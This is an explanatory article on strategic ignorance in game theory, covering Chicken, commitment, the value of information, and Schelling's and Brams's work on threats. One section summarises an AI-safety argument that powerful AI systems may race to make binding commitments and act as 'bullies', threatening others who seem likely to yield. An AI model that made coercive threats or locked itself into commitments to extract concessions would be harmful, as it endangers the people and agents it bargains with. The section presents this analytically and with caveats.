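# Strategic ignorance: when learning about another agent's commitments makes an agent worse off

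## What is the claim that learning can hurt an agent?

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn something because others will know of that choice and act differently. In game theory, the branch of mathematics that models situations in which each party's best action depends on what the others do, there are games where learning more leaves a party worse off. This contradicts the common-sense view that more knowledge can't hurt because a person can always disregard a useless fact. Economists have taught these exceptions to undergraduates for years. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether powerful AI systems might rashly bind themselves for the same reason, before learning much about anyone else.

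The game of Chicken is the usual example. Two drivers, Ann and Bob, speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and each would like the other to swerve. If both swerve, nobody gains or loses. If only one swerves, that driver loses a little face and the other wins a little glory. If neither does, they crash. A payoff is a number that records how good an outcome is for a player. Here are the payoffs for Chicken, with Ann's first in each pair:

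| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Ann goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the other player does. If Bob swerves, Ann's best response is to go straight (+1 rather than 0). If Bob goes straight, her best response is to swerve (−1 rather than −10). Usually she does not know which he will do, so she has to compare average payoffs. If she thinks he will go straight with probability p, swerving gives her −p on average, and going straight gives her (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10), which is 1 − 11p. The two are equal when p is 0.1, so Ann should swerve if she thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that Bob will go straight.

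A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has three equilibria. In one, Ann goes straight and Bob swerves; in another, Bob goes straight and Ann swerves. In the third, a mixed equilibrium, both players randomise, each going straight with probability 0.1 and swerving with probability 0.9. When Bob does this, Ann's two actions have the same expected payoff, so she has no reason to stop randomising, and the same holds for him. Each driver's expected payoff is −0.1. The small wins and losses cancel out, so this comes entirely from the crashes, which happen on average once in a hundred meetings. The mixed equilibrium is the only one that treats the drivers alike, which makes it the natural benchmark for two strangers with nothing to tell them apart.

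### What changes when Bob can see

So far neither driver has seen the other's choice, which makes this a simultaneous game. Suppose instead that Ann bolts her steering wheel in the straight-ahead position before the start, and Bob watches her do it. Ann has made a commitment, a decision that she cannot later revise. Bob now gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he goes straight, so he swerves, and Ann gets +1.

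If Ann had only announced that she would go straight, the announcement would not have been credible. Bob would have had no good reason to believe she would do it, since she too would rather swerve than crash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry has a similar example about land. A landowner wants his neighbour's plot at a low price, and announces that he will build a foul-smelling sewage plant next to it unless she sells. Building the plant would hurt him as well, so she can ignore the announcement. He then signs a contract to supply local farmers with treated sewage, with an escape clause that releases him only if he can double the size of his lot. Now he must build unless she sells, so she has a reason to sell. His announcement was a threat from the start, meaning a declared intention to do something harmful to both sides unless the other side complies, but only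 the contract made it credible. The entry concludes from such cases that a player in a game can gain by visibly giving up options, even though extra options never hurt someone who is choosing alone and can ignore them.

Some commitments benefit both sides. In another of the entry's examples, two poachers plan to hunt an antelope, and the one with the truck could drive off with the kill. His partner fits the truck with an alarm that only she can switch off. The driver welcomes the alarm, because without it she couldn't trust his promise to share and there would be no hunt. Responding to other people's commitments is therefore a defect only when somebody uses it to extract a concession.

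In the driving case, Ann is the leader, the player who moves or commits first, and Bob is the follower, who acts after learning what she did. Acting later does not make Bob a follower unless he has learned this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two competing firms, one of which fixes its marketing campaign months before the other. If neither knows what the other has decided, they are still playing a simultaneous game. Likewise, Bob would not be a follower if Ann had bolted her wheel in a closed garage and he had heard nothing of it.

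Bob gets −1 as a follower, but his expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium of the simultaneous game is −0.1, so seeing the other player's move first leaves him 0.9 worse off. The lecture overview in Open Yale Courses' *Backward induction* (2008) states the general result that having more information can hurt a player if the other players know he will have it and change their behaviour as a result.

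Bob is worse off only because Ann knew beforehand that he would look. Once she has bolted her wheel, seeing it helps him, because he gets −1 instead of the −1.9 he would expect if he went on randomising in ignorance. If she had known that he would not look, and that he would still go straight one time in ten, bolting the wheel would have gained her nothing, because going straight against such a driver is worth −0.1, which is what she expects without the bolt.

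Ignorance does not guarantee Bob his −0.1, because the simultaneous game also has an equilibrium in which he swerves and gets −1. Still, none of its equilibria gives him less than the follower's payoff, and two give him more. Chicken is also a special kind of game, and in others learning can help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while a hunter waits at one of them. If the bridges are equally safe and both choose at random, he escapes two times in three. If he learns where she is waiting, he escapes every time, so she would be foolish to commit herself in public. Open Yale Courses likewise treats it as a myth that moving first is always an advantage. The claim that learning hurts requires a game in which one side can make a commitment and benefit from the other side's best reply to it.

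### The argument in steps

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on a website for AI safety research, argued that any agent that decides as Bob does has the same problem, not just reckless drivers. The economist Thomas Schelling had analysed the power of visible commitments decades before. The newer discussion mostly adds the question of what an agent should do once it understands its own weakness.

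1. A best-responder, meaning an agent that always picks the action with the best expected consequences given what it now knows, yields to any commitment it knows of when yielding is the less bad option.
2. Other agents foresee this, so they commit first and make sure that the best-responder finds out.
3. The best-responder would therefore do better not to know about their commitments, provided that the others knew it would not know.
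4. Looking at other agents and thinking about them both raise the chance of finding out what they have committed to.
5. So the best-responder has a reason to commit itself before it looks or thinks.

Kokotajlo calls a best-responder a "consequentialist", by which he means an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions. It does not care about history, including whether someone deliberately made its present options bad. He concedes that this definition is fuzzy, but he wants to exclude definitions so loose that obeying the moral law counts as a consequence. In *The Commitment Races problem*, he writes that such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. He also considers them cowards, because their choices at any time t are "cravenly submissive to the commitments they've learned about by t".

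The t is a point on an agent's own timeline of learning about the others. Kokotajlo says outright that "first" and "later" do not refer to clock time, which he regards as only a helpful metaphor. The order depends on which commitments each agent has learned about by the time it chooses. If Ann bolts her wheel on Monday and Bob bolts his on Tuesday without having heard about hers, she has no lead over him in this sense, and they will both go straight.

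### How firm each step is

Step 1 is nearly true by definition. If Bob always takes the better of two payoffs, he takes −1 over −10. Causal decision theory, a leading account of rational choice, also implies that Bob should swerve. Under this theory, an agent should pick the action that will cause the best results on average, treating as fixed whatever the action cannot influence, and Bob cannot unbolt Ann's wheel.

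Best-responders do not always yield, however, because they also consider how yielding would affect later encounters. In Kokotajlo's example of a schoolyard bully, even a consequentialist keeps its lunch money if handing it over would invite much more bullying later. Likewise in Chicken, if swerving today would reduce Bob's payoffs in future encounters by more than 9, his best response to the bolted wheel is to go straight and crash. The argument is about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for later encounters to change the best response. Kokotajlo adds that the leader's advantage can survive even in repeated games with significant reputational effects, and cites the folk theorem, a result that a very wide range of arrangements can be equilibria when players meet repeatedly. The theorem shows that such lopsided arrangements are possible, but not how likely players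 are to end up in one.

No theorem settles whether any real person or machine is a best-responder. Treating them as best-responders is an assumption that experiments can test.

Ann's reasoning in step 2 also follows mathematically, given some assumptions. She uses backward induction, which means working back from the possible endings to the present choice. If she bolts her wheel straight, Bob swerves and she gets +1. If she bolts it to swerve, Bob goes straight and she gets −1. If she leaves it alone, she expects −0.1. So she bolts it straight. This assumes that she can bind herself, that Bob will notice, and that he will choose his best response. If there is a probability q that he misses the bolt or drives on regardless, bolting it straight gives her an expected payoff of 1 − 11q. That is better than −0.1 only if q is below 0.1, so she has to be more than 90 per cent sure that he will notice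 the bolt and swerve.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could be that sure. Critics think a sufficiently intelligent agent would not be the kind that yields, and that others would see this and leave it alone. Kokotajlo hopes they are right but does not want to count on it. He also thinks that binding oneself to a commitment, which is hard for humans, would be much easier for an AI system that can change its own code.

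Step 3 follows from the payoffs in Chicken, given its proviso that Ann knows about Bob's blindfold. If she doesn't know, the blindfold doesn't help Bob, because she bolts her wheel anyway and he gets −1.9, the payoff of a driver who randomises in ignorance.

Step 4 is an assumption about how agents come to know things, so nobody can derive it from a payoff table. It is hardly controversial that an agent can learn about a commitment by looking, but the assumption that an agent can also learn about it by thinking is stranger. If Bob knows Ann well enough, he might work out at home that she will certainly have bolted her wheel, which puts him in the same position as watching her do it. How often real agents could predict each other that well is an open question.

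Step 5 is the most contested part and is easy to overstate. Suppose Ann has already bolted her wheel with fixed probability r, whatever Bob does, and that if she hasn't, Bob can still bolt his in time for her to see it and yield. If Bob bolts without looking, his expected payoff is 1 − 11r. If he looks first and bolts only if she hasn't, it is 1 − 2r, which is better for any r above zero. Bolting without looking can benefit Bob only if Ann's decision depends on what she expects him to do, so that she bolts if she expects him to look and doesn't otherwise. Even then, this reason is not decisive, because Ann may have reasoned the same way and bolted her own wheel without looking, in which case both drivers get −10.

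Kokotajlo accepts that agents also have a motive to learn more before doing anything drastic, but he claims that the incentive to commit early makes them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He labelled the post's claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held. In a note added in September 2020, he called the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about, though the post's conclusion still says he is not certain it is a big problem.

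## When is information worth having, and when is its value negative?

The value of information is the change in an agent's expected payoff from having a piece of information rather than lacking it. For Bob in Chicken, seeing Ann's move first had a value of −0.9. Information can't have negative value for someone who decides alone, as long as it is free and they handle it correctly. Deciding alone here means being uncertain only about things like the weather or a coin flip, which game theorists call "nature" and which don't adjust to what anyone knows.

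### Deciding alone

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth describes a bettor who thinks two horses, A and B, are equally likely to win a race. She can back either one, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can stay out. Backing a horse would earn her 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2, or −$0.50 on average, so she stays out. Suppose she can first hear an accurate weather report. She thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, and gives A a three-in-four chance in rain and B a three-in-four chance in sunshine. Whatever the forecast, she can back the favoured horse and expect 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2, or $0.25, so the report is worth 25 cents to her.

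The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967. Let p(E) be the probability that the bettor will learn E, and let U(f | E) be the expected payoff of action f given E. If she learns first, she can choose a different action for each E. If she chooses now, she has to pick one action for all of them. Good's result is that

Σ p(E) × max U(f | E) ≥ max Σ p(E) × U(f | E),

where "max" means taking the best available action and Σ means adding up over everything she might learn. To see why, take the action that looks best now. After learning E she can still take it, so the best action given E must be at least as good, given E, as that one. Since this is true for every E, it is true on average. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever she learns. She may still be unlucky, of course, and lose $2 on a horse that the weather favoured.

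Before Good, Ramsey proved in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note he never published himself, that free knowledge is worth having in expectation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces a similar argument to a 1931 paper.

In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell proved a theorem comparing sources of information. As Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) state it in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, one source is at least as good as another in every one-person decision problem exactly when garbling the first, which means scrambling its signal at random, can reproduce the second. If a friend passes on the weather report but mishears it one time in five, for example, the bettor gets a garbled version of the report. When neither source is a garbled version of the other, as with a weather report and a rumour about a jockey's health,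 the better one depends on the bets on offer.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

Good's proof assumes that the bettor is certain she will conditionalise, meaning that after learning E, her confidence in any claim will equal her current confidence in it given E. Neth argues that nobody should be certain that they will conditionalise, and that without this certainty, free information can have negative value.

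In his simplest case, a bettor may bet on the second of two fair coin flips. As in the horse race, she can win $1, lose $2 or stay out. Seeing the first flip is useless to her because the flips are independent. But she thinks there is a small probability ε that seeing it would make her commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90 per cent confident that the second flip will land on the other side. She would then take a bet with an expected value of −$0.50, so seeing the first flip has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars.

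The information in Neth's second case is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and after seeing one head the bettor should give another head a probability of two-thirds. A small bet, which wins or loses $1, is then worth a third of a dollar. A reckless bet, which wins $2 or loses $10, is worth −$2, but she might take it if she read too much into the first flip. (Neth has her become 90 per cent confident of another head, but the two bets tie at that point, so she must be slightly more confident to prefer the reckless one.) If she gives probability ε to making this mistake, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is above one-seventh. Neth also proves that any doubt about whether she will conditionalise makes information harmful in some possible set of choices, provided that the errors are unrelated to which action is best. That set need not include the choice at hand, and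 a bettor with slight doubts should still look at the biased coin.

Neth discusses investors who avoid checking their shares every day for fear of overreacting to small movements. This isn't strategic ignorance, because their reason for avoiding the information doesn't depend on anyone else's response.

### Adding a second player

Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues observe in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* that standard economic models leave no real role for ignorance, because they assume a person can look at free data privately and process it perfectly. Neth's bettors do not process data perfectly. Even someone who does may lack privacy when other people are involved.

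A simple card game shows how much worse off information can make an agent. Someone draws a card from a shuffled pack that is half red and half black. The first caller names a colour aloud, then the second caller does the same. If they name the same colour, each gets 1. If they differ, whoever is right gets 50 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose neither caller has seen the card. The second caller can name the same colour as the first and get 1, or name the other colour and have an even chance of getting 50. She names the other colour, which gives each caller an expected payoff of 25.

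Now suppose the first caller looks at the card while the second caller watches him do it. If she copies his call, he gets 1 whichever colour he names. If she disagrees, he gets 50 for naming the true colour and nothing for naming the false one, so he names the true colour. She knows this and copies him, and each of them gets 1, which is 24 less than if he had not looked.

He might promise to forget the card and call at random. If she believed him, she would name the other colour, but then he would get 50 by breaking his promise and only 25 on average by keeping it. So she has no reason to believe him.

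Good's proof fails here because it assumes that someone who has learned something can still take the action that looked best before and expect the same payoff from it on average. After looking, the first caller can still name a colour at random, but doing so is no longer worth 25 to him, because the second caller now copies whatever he says.

It also matters who looks. If the second caller openly looks at the card, she copies the first caller when he is right and gets 1, and contradicts him when he is wrong and gets 50. Her expected payoff rises from 25 to 25.5, and his falls to 0.5. She gains because nobody moves after her and the first caller can't protect himself by choosing one colour over the other, so she is in effect deciding alone.

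### Secret and open learning

The first caller's expected payoff depends on whether he has looked and on whether the second caller thinks he has:

| | She thinks he has not looked | She thinks he has looked |
|---|---|---|
| **He has not looked** | 25 | 1 |
| **He has looked** | 50 | 1 |

Looking secretly raises his payoff from 25 to 50, while looking openly lowers it from 25 to 1. In either column, having looked is at least as good for him as not having looked, so the harm comes from the second caller's belief that he has looked.

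Learning in secret does not lower an agent's expected payoff if the other players will behave the same way whatever the agent learns. The agent can then treat them as part of nature, and Good's proof applies again. But the agent must be right about how they will behave, and the secret has to last. If the first caller is never wrong, for example, the others will soon start copying him.

Being openly ignorant is valuable when others would otherwise suspect that you know. If the first caller hasn't looked but the second caller believes he has, the first caller gets 1. If he can prove that he hasn't looked, he expects 25. Secretly refusing to look would not help him. Taneva and Wiseman, in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, study players who can publicly refuse to view their own signals. The designer of those signals has to make the players willing to look. Otherwise the outcome may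 be far from the intended one, even if the designer only wants to maximise the players' payoffs.

Teneketzis and Castanon (1987), in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*, analyze both kinds of learning in a different family of games. Nature picks one of two games, and the players disagree about which is more likely, though each assumes that the other shares his estimate. Teneketzis and Castanon call information "secret" if the other player is unaware that anyone has it, and "private" if both know who has it. They leave the payoffs as letters, but 10, 6, 5 and 0 fit their conditions. With those payoffs and two equally likely games, the second player's expected payoff is 7.5 if neither player knows which game it is, 10 if she finds out secretly, and only 6 if the first player knows that she has found out, because he then switches to an action that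 is worse for her. His own expected payoffs in these three cases are 3, 5 and 5.5. In this family of games, the informed player can lose while the uninformed player gains only when their beliefs differ.

In *The Positive Value of Information*, the game theorist Abraham Neyman (1991) objected to the idea that information can hurt. He argued that the usual examples compare equilibria of two different games, one with an informed player and one without. He thought the comparison should be made within a single larger game, and proved that if only one player's information improves in such a game, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium.

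We can enlarge the card game in the same way. Suppose the first caller sees the card with probability s, and the second caller knows s but not whether he has seen it. If he hasn't, he calls at random, so his call is wrong with probability (1 − s)/2. She expects 25 × (1 − s) from contradicting him and 1 from copying him, so she copies him only if s is above 0.96. When s is below 0.96, he gets 50 if he has seen the card and 25 on average if he hasn't. When s is above 0.96, he gets 1 either way. For any fixed s, seeing the card never hurts him, as Neyman's theorem implies. But raising s from 0.95 to 0.97 cuts his expected payoff from 48.75 to 1.

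In Neyman's result, the harm comes from what others believe about how well informed an agent is. An agent that can look only in public changes those beliefs whenever it changes its own information, so it can still benefit from staying ignorant.

### Games in which more information always helps

Lehrer and Rosenberg note that more information cannot lower a player's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. By the minimax theorem, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does. A player who learns more can still use that strategy, and the guarantee holds even if the opponent knows that the player has learned more. Finding out where the hunter is therefore cannot make the fugitive at the three bridges worse off.

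Information doesn't reduce the payoff that players can guarantee themselves against the worst behaviour of others. In the card game, the most the first caller could guarantee himself was 1, not 25, both before and after he looked, because the second caller could always copy him. Bob's guarantee in Chicken is −1, whether or not he sees Ann's move. Players get more than their guarantee when others find it worthwhile to behave better, and information can make them lose that extra payoff.

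Lehrer and Rosenberg extended Blackwell's theorem to long repeated zero-sum games in which only one player receives a signal about the payoffs. The opponent sees all of that player's actions, so using the signal may reveal it. Even so, one source of information is at least as good as another for the informed player under all payoffs exactly when it is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

Information is also safe when the players' interests coincide completely. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, consider games with a unique Pareto payoff profile. A payoff profile lists what each player gets, and it is Pareto optimal if nobody could get more without someone else getting less. If there is only one such profile, it gives every player their highest feasible payoff. An example is two friends trying to meet at whichever of two cafés is open.

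Bassan and colleagues prove that this best profile is then an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium with less information gives each player the same payoff or a lower one. The profile is an equilibrium because nobody would move away from one that already gives them their maximum. Having less information can't lead to a better outcome, because players with more information could ignore the extra facts and achieve the same thing. There may still be bad equilibria. For example, two friends who both know which café is open may each go to the closed one because each expects the other to be there.

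Bassan and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the range of possible payoffs is a convex compact polyhedron and the players' interests conflict at all, so that there is more than one Pareto-optimal profile, then there is a game with that range in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. The range of payoffs alone is therefore not enough to rule out harm, though information need not be harmful in every such game. Chicken and the card game both mix conflict with common interest, as most bargaining does, so neither theorem guarantees that more information won't harm the players.

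### Pricing small changes in information

Most of these comparisons are between knowing nothing and knowing everything. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, instead ask what a very small change in information is worth to a player who receives a noisy signal. Changing the noise slightly changes how much the signal reveals, and it also changes the equilibrium and therefore the player's expected payoff. The marginal value of information is the change in expected payoff divided by the change in the amount of information. They measure that amount as the average increase in the logarithm of the probability the player assigns to the truth after seeing the signal.

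Bertschinger and colleagues warn that before-and-after comparisons are ambiguous when a game has several equilibria, because the result depends on which ones are compared. In Chicken, for example, Bob gets −1 as a follower, so seeing Ann's move is worth −0.9 to him if they would otherwise have randomised, −2 if she would otherwise have swerved for him, and 0 if he would have swerved anyway. They resolve the ambiguity by following a single equilibrium as the noise changes slightly. This makes the calculation definite, but it doesn't establish which equilibrium real players would have been in.

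There is a proof that almost every game can have a negative marginal value of information unless there are limits on how the game may change. If several features of a signal can vary at once, some adjustment will usually reduce the total amount of information while raising a player's payoff. This is less alarming than it sounds, because even someone deciding alone might gladly exchange a long report on irrelevant matters for one useful fact. Blackwell's theorem still holds, because the useful fact isn't a garbled version of the long report.

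The harm can occur even when the game has only one equilibrium, with or without the information. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses an example by the economist Martin Osborne. Player 1 can play safe and get 1, or trust Player 2 and get 2 if she cooperates and nothing if she doesn't. If he trusts her, Player 2 gets 2 for cooperating. She can instead gamble on which of two equally likely states is true, getting 3 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. If she doesn't know the state, gambling gets her only 1.5 on average, so she cooperates, Player 1 trusts her, and both get 2. If Player 1 knows that she has learned the state, he expects her to take the 3, so he plays safe and gets 1, while she gets a small payoff that is always below 1.5. They move simultaneously, so he acts on a prediction of her choice without seeing it.

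### Facts about the world and other people's moves

The card game and Osborne's game involve facts that nobody chose. The card stays the same colour whether or not anyone looks at it. But in Chicken, Bob learns about a choice Ann made because she expected him to see it.

A firm can earn less when it sees its rival's output before choosing its own. Bertschinger and colleagues use the example of a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much of the same product to make. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total output. If the firms choose simultaneously, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first firm makes 6, the second firm's best response is 3, and the price falls to 3. The first firm then earns 18 and the second earns 9, which is 7 less than it earns when they choose simultaneously.

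Good's proof fails at a different step in this case. It assumes that the probabilities of what one might learn are the same whether or not one learns it. That is true of a card, but the rival's output rises from 4 to 6 because the second firm will see it.

The other side may want an agent to stay ignorant or to be informed. In the card game, the second caller loses 24 when the first caller looks, so she would help him stay ignorant. Sometimes everyone prefers a fact about the world to stay hidden. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 result that better public information can make people who share risks worse off. For example, two farmers who know that hail will destroy one of their crops may agree to split whatever survives, but if a forecast first reveals whose crop it will be, the lucky farmer has no reason to agree. When the information is about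 a player's move, that player may gain if others learn of it. The first firm earns an extra 2 if its rival finds out how much it has produced, so it has a reason to publish its output even if the rival would rather not know.

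## Why does noticing a commitment make it work?

A commitment changes the outcome of a game only through the other player's response to it. A bargaining game called a demand game shows this. Ann and Bob have $10 to share, and each claims a whole number of dollars. If the claims add up to $10 or less, each gets what they claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Suppose Ann claims first and can't revise her claim, and Bob sees it before he makes his own. If she claims $9, Bob gets $1 by claiming $1 and nothing by claiming more, so he claims $1 if he best-responds. Ann can't safely claim the whole $10, because Bob would then get nothing whatever he did and would have no reason to leave the money to her.

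Now suppose Bob has to claim without seeing Ann's claim. Ann claiming $9 and Bob claiming $1 is still an equilibrium, but so is every other pair of claims that adds up to exactly $10, such as $8 and $2 or $5 and $5. In each case, neither can do better by changing only their own claim, because asking for more would push the total over $10 and asking for less would get them less. The rules don't favour any of these splits over the others. If Bob expects an even split and claims $5, Ann gets nothing by claiming $9.

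Bob can base his claim on Ann's only if he sees hers. Otherwise he has to guess what she claimed, and she can't change his guess by claiming more. So no matter how firmly she commits to claiming $9, she can't be sure of getting it.

Suppose Bob sees Ann's claim with probability v and claims $5 when he doesn't see it. Claiming $9 then gets her an average of 9v dollars, while claiming $5 gets her $5 for certain, so she should claim $9 only if v is above five-ninths, or about 56 per cent. If she knows v is 50 per cent, she claims $5 and Bob gets $5. If she knows it is 60 per cent, she claims $9, and Bob gets $1 when he sees the claim and nothing otherwise, an average of 60 cents.

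### What a threat needs

Ann's claim works like a threat, since Bob must accept $1 or both get nothing. A threat succeeds only if the target receives it, understands it, believes it and can do what it demands. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave examples of failure at each of these steps, many from ordinary life.

A threat has to come before the act it is meant to prevent. The target's best defence is therefore to act first, because the threatener then has no reason to retaliate. Police officers with numbered tickets that can't be erased can write down a car's licence number before speaking to the driver, who is then too late to threaten them. A threat also takes more than moving first. In one of the essay's games, a player who only fixes his choice in advance loses no matter who moves first. He can win only by binding himself to a conditional plan to do nothing if the other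 player holds back and to harm them both if she doesn't.

The threat also has to reach its target. A racketeer can't sell protection to a shopkeeper he never finds at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't contact the family. Schelling suggested that a law confining the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred would make the crime less profitable, though he admitted it might be impractical. The target must then recognise the threat as a threat. If Bob hears "$9" as an opening bid in a friendly haggle, he will answer with $5.

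Getting the target to believe a threat is harder, because carrying it out would usually hurt the threatener too. Schelling remarks that a man who comes to the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Threatening greater harm doesn't always help. A threat of atomic destruction over a small misdemeanour might well deter people if they believed it, but they may think it too awful to be real. A contract to carry out the threat isn't enough either if the target can find the third party who holds the contract and pay for the threatener's release.

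Finally, a threat is useless against someone who can't comply. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks, so a robber would gain nothing by threatening him. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion because they can't prove how they voted. Complying must also leave the target with something, which is why Ann leaves Bob his dollar. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) observed that an enemy without a tolerable way out may react like a trapped lion, and that a threat of destruction may deter him only if he can expect to survive by complying.

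### Oaths, letters and people nobody can reach

In Schelling's account, ordinary haggling has the same problem as the demand game in which Bob can't see. A buyer and a seller would both accept any price within some range rather than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other. Whatever price they settle on, at least one of them would have given way further, so there is "no resting place". One of them can create a resting place by making it worse for himself to give way than to lose the sale.

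Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would leave him more than $1,000 worse off than not buying at all. If the seller knows about the bet, she can only take $16,000 or keep the house. If she doesn't, she may hold out for $18,000 and lose a sale they both wanted. Schelling calls such a device a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the buyer can make it fully evident and understandable to the seller.

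Schelling then imagines a society in which everybody treats an offer made with the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows the worst price the other would accept, the bargaining is over as soon as one of them says the words. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets the house for $16,000, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". The first offer wins because the other side hears it while still free to respond. Schelling finds it remarkable that people and nations in the real world have no such simple, universal way to bind themselves. In most cases, one has to investigate who can commit, how, and whether the other side will recognize the commitment.

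Next he has the two sides bargain by letter. The oath binds its writer when it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the letters cross in the post, with the buyer bound to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000, there is no sale.

Suppose that in the $10 game, Ann and Bob each decide whether to sign a letter claiming $9 or to wait for the post. If only one of them signs, the other reads the letter and takes $1. If neither signs, they split the money evenly. If both sign, their letters cross and they get nothing. When Bob signs with probability c, signing is worth 9(1 − c) to Ann and waiting is worth c + 5(1 − c), so signing is better whenever c is below 0.8. In the symmetric equilibrium, each signs with probability 0.8, so both sign 64 per cent of the time. Each gets $1.80 on average, but would get $5 if both waited.

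Schelling notes that awareness of this danger can deter people from committing. The deterrent is stronger when a deadlock is much worse than giving in. Here a deadlock costs each of them only the dollar they would have got by giving in, so the danger does little to deter them. In Chicken, where a crash is far worse than swerving, each driver goes straight only one time in ten.

If messages can reach only one side, the side they can't reach may have the advantage. Schelling argues that a party who is, and is "known to be", unavailable for messages can't be deterred by the other's commitment, because he never hears of it. If Ann knows that Bob won't open her letter, she knows she can't stop him from signing his own. She does better to wait for his letter and take $1 than to sign and probably get nothing. Even someone whose own letters never get through can benefit if he seems unaware of it,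 because the other side then has to fear that he will bind himself without realising that his letter didn't arrive.

Ignorance of the other side's customs can have the same effect. Suppose that in Ann's town a trader makes an offer final by touching her hat, and that Bob, a stranger, mistakes this for a greeting. If Ann knows he will misread it, she can see that binding herself to $9 would probably end in a deadlock. Schelling argues that not knowing the other party's "commitment ceremonies" can be an advantage "if the ignorance is fully appreciated", because the other party then realises that only their own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

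The stranger could learn the custom. Schelling also mentions an adversary too unintelligent to understand a threat of mutual destruction, and so impossible to deter with one. He says something similar about madmen and small children in *The Strategy of Conflict*. These cases are part of his broader argument that apparent weakness is often an advantage in bargaining. But someone who can't understand threats also misses warnings that would help him. Some threats only tell the other side what one would do anyway, such as fight if attacked, and Schelling points out that these benefit both sides when they succeed in deterring.

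In all of these cases, ignorance protects only if the other side knows about it. Schelling thinks that genuine ignorance, obstinacy or disbelief may be the best defence, since it may be more convincing than a pretence. But if it fails to convince the threatener and he commits himself anyway, both sides lose. Suppose Bob can't see Ann's claim and claims $5 because he expects an even split. If Ann knows he can't see, she also claims $5 and they get $5 each. If she thinks he can, she claims $9 and they both get nothing. If Bob had only been pretending not to see, he could still have avoided this by dropping his claim to $1.

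Timing matters for the same reason. Schelling writes that it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat if the other side is already committed to it. Being unreachable protects someone only if the other side can see that they are unreachable before it commits. Schelling thought that destroying the channels of communication might work even if its purpose was obvious, which would make it a deliberate way to avoid learning of a threat.

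### The all-knowing driver

Being unreachable doesn't protect a player who can work out what the other side will do without a message. Brams (1983) considered the extreme case in *Superior Beings*, where he used game theory to ask how an omniscient or omnipotent being would fare against an ordinary person. He found that the omniscient player loses in Chicken, and called this the paradox of omniscience.

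Omniscience here means the ability to predict the other player's choice. Suppose Bob has this ability and Ann knows it, and both drivers choose at the same moment, with neither steering wheel bolted. If Ann is going to swerve, Bob foresees it and goes straight, so she gets −1. If she is going to go straight, Bob foresees it and swerves, so she gets +1. Ann therefore goes straight, and Bob gets −1.

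Because Bob foresees what Ann will do, she doesn't have to send him a threat or make sure he understands it. She also doesn't have to prove that she isn't bluffing, since he would foresee a bluff. For the threat to work, Bob only has to yield, which he will do if he is a best-responder. But a driver known to refuse might never face the choice of whether to yield.

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of the book, Brams examined the 78 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and can rank the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. Only six, including Chicken, are vulnerable to the paradox. In these games, neither player has an action that is best whatever the other does and that would lead to the same outcome without omniscience. That outcome is guaranteed only if one player is omniscient and the other knows it. Six is a small share of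 the types of game, but the count doesn't show how often people or machines face each type.

In two further games, the paradox hurts both players. Both would prefer another outcome, but to reach it the predictor would have to pass up something even better for himself, and the other player knows he wouldn't. These games resemble Osborne's, in which Player 1 stops trusting Player 2 once he knows she has learned the state.

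Brams suggests viewing the omniscient player's loss as a trade for foreknowledge, which has value of its own. In his 1982 article *Omniscience and omnipotence*, he also claimed that the paradox disappears if the other player is omniscient too. In Chicken this is true in a limited sense. Neither driver has a known weakness that the other lacks, and if each correctly foresees the other's choice and makes the best response to it, exactly one of them swerves. But their foresight doesn't determine which one, and whoever swerves still gets −1.

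Brams's other resolution changes the rules. In ordinary Chicken, each driver chooses once. In his theory of moves, the first choices only set a starting position, and the players then take turns to switch or stay, looking ahead as they do. Suppose both drivers start out swerving. If Ann switches to going straight, Bob can do the same, which puts them on course for a crash. On her next turn, Ann does better to swerve again, which leaves Bob with +1 and her with −1. She foresees this, so she doesn't switch, and both get 0.

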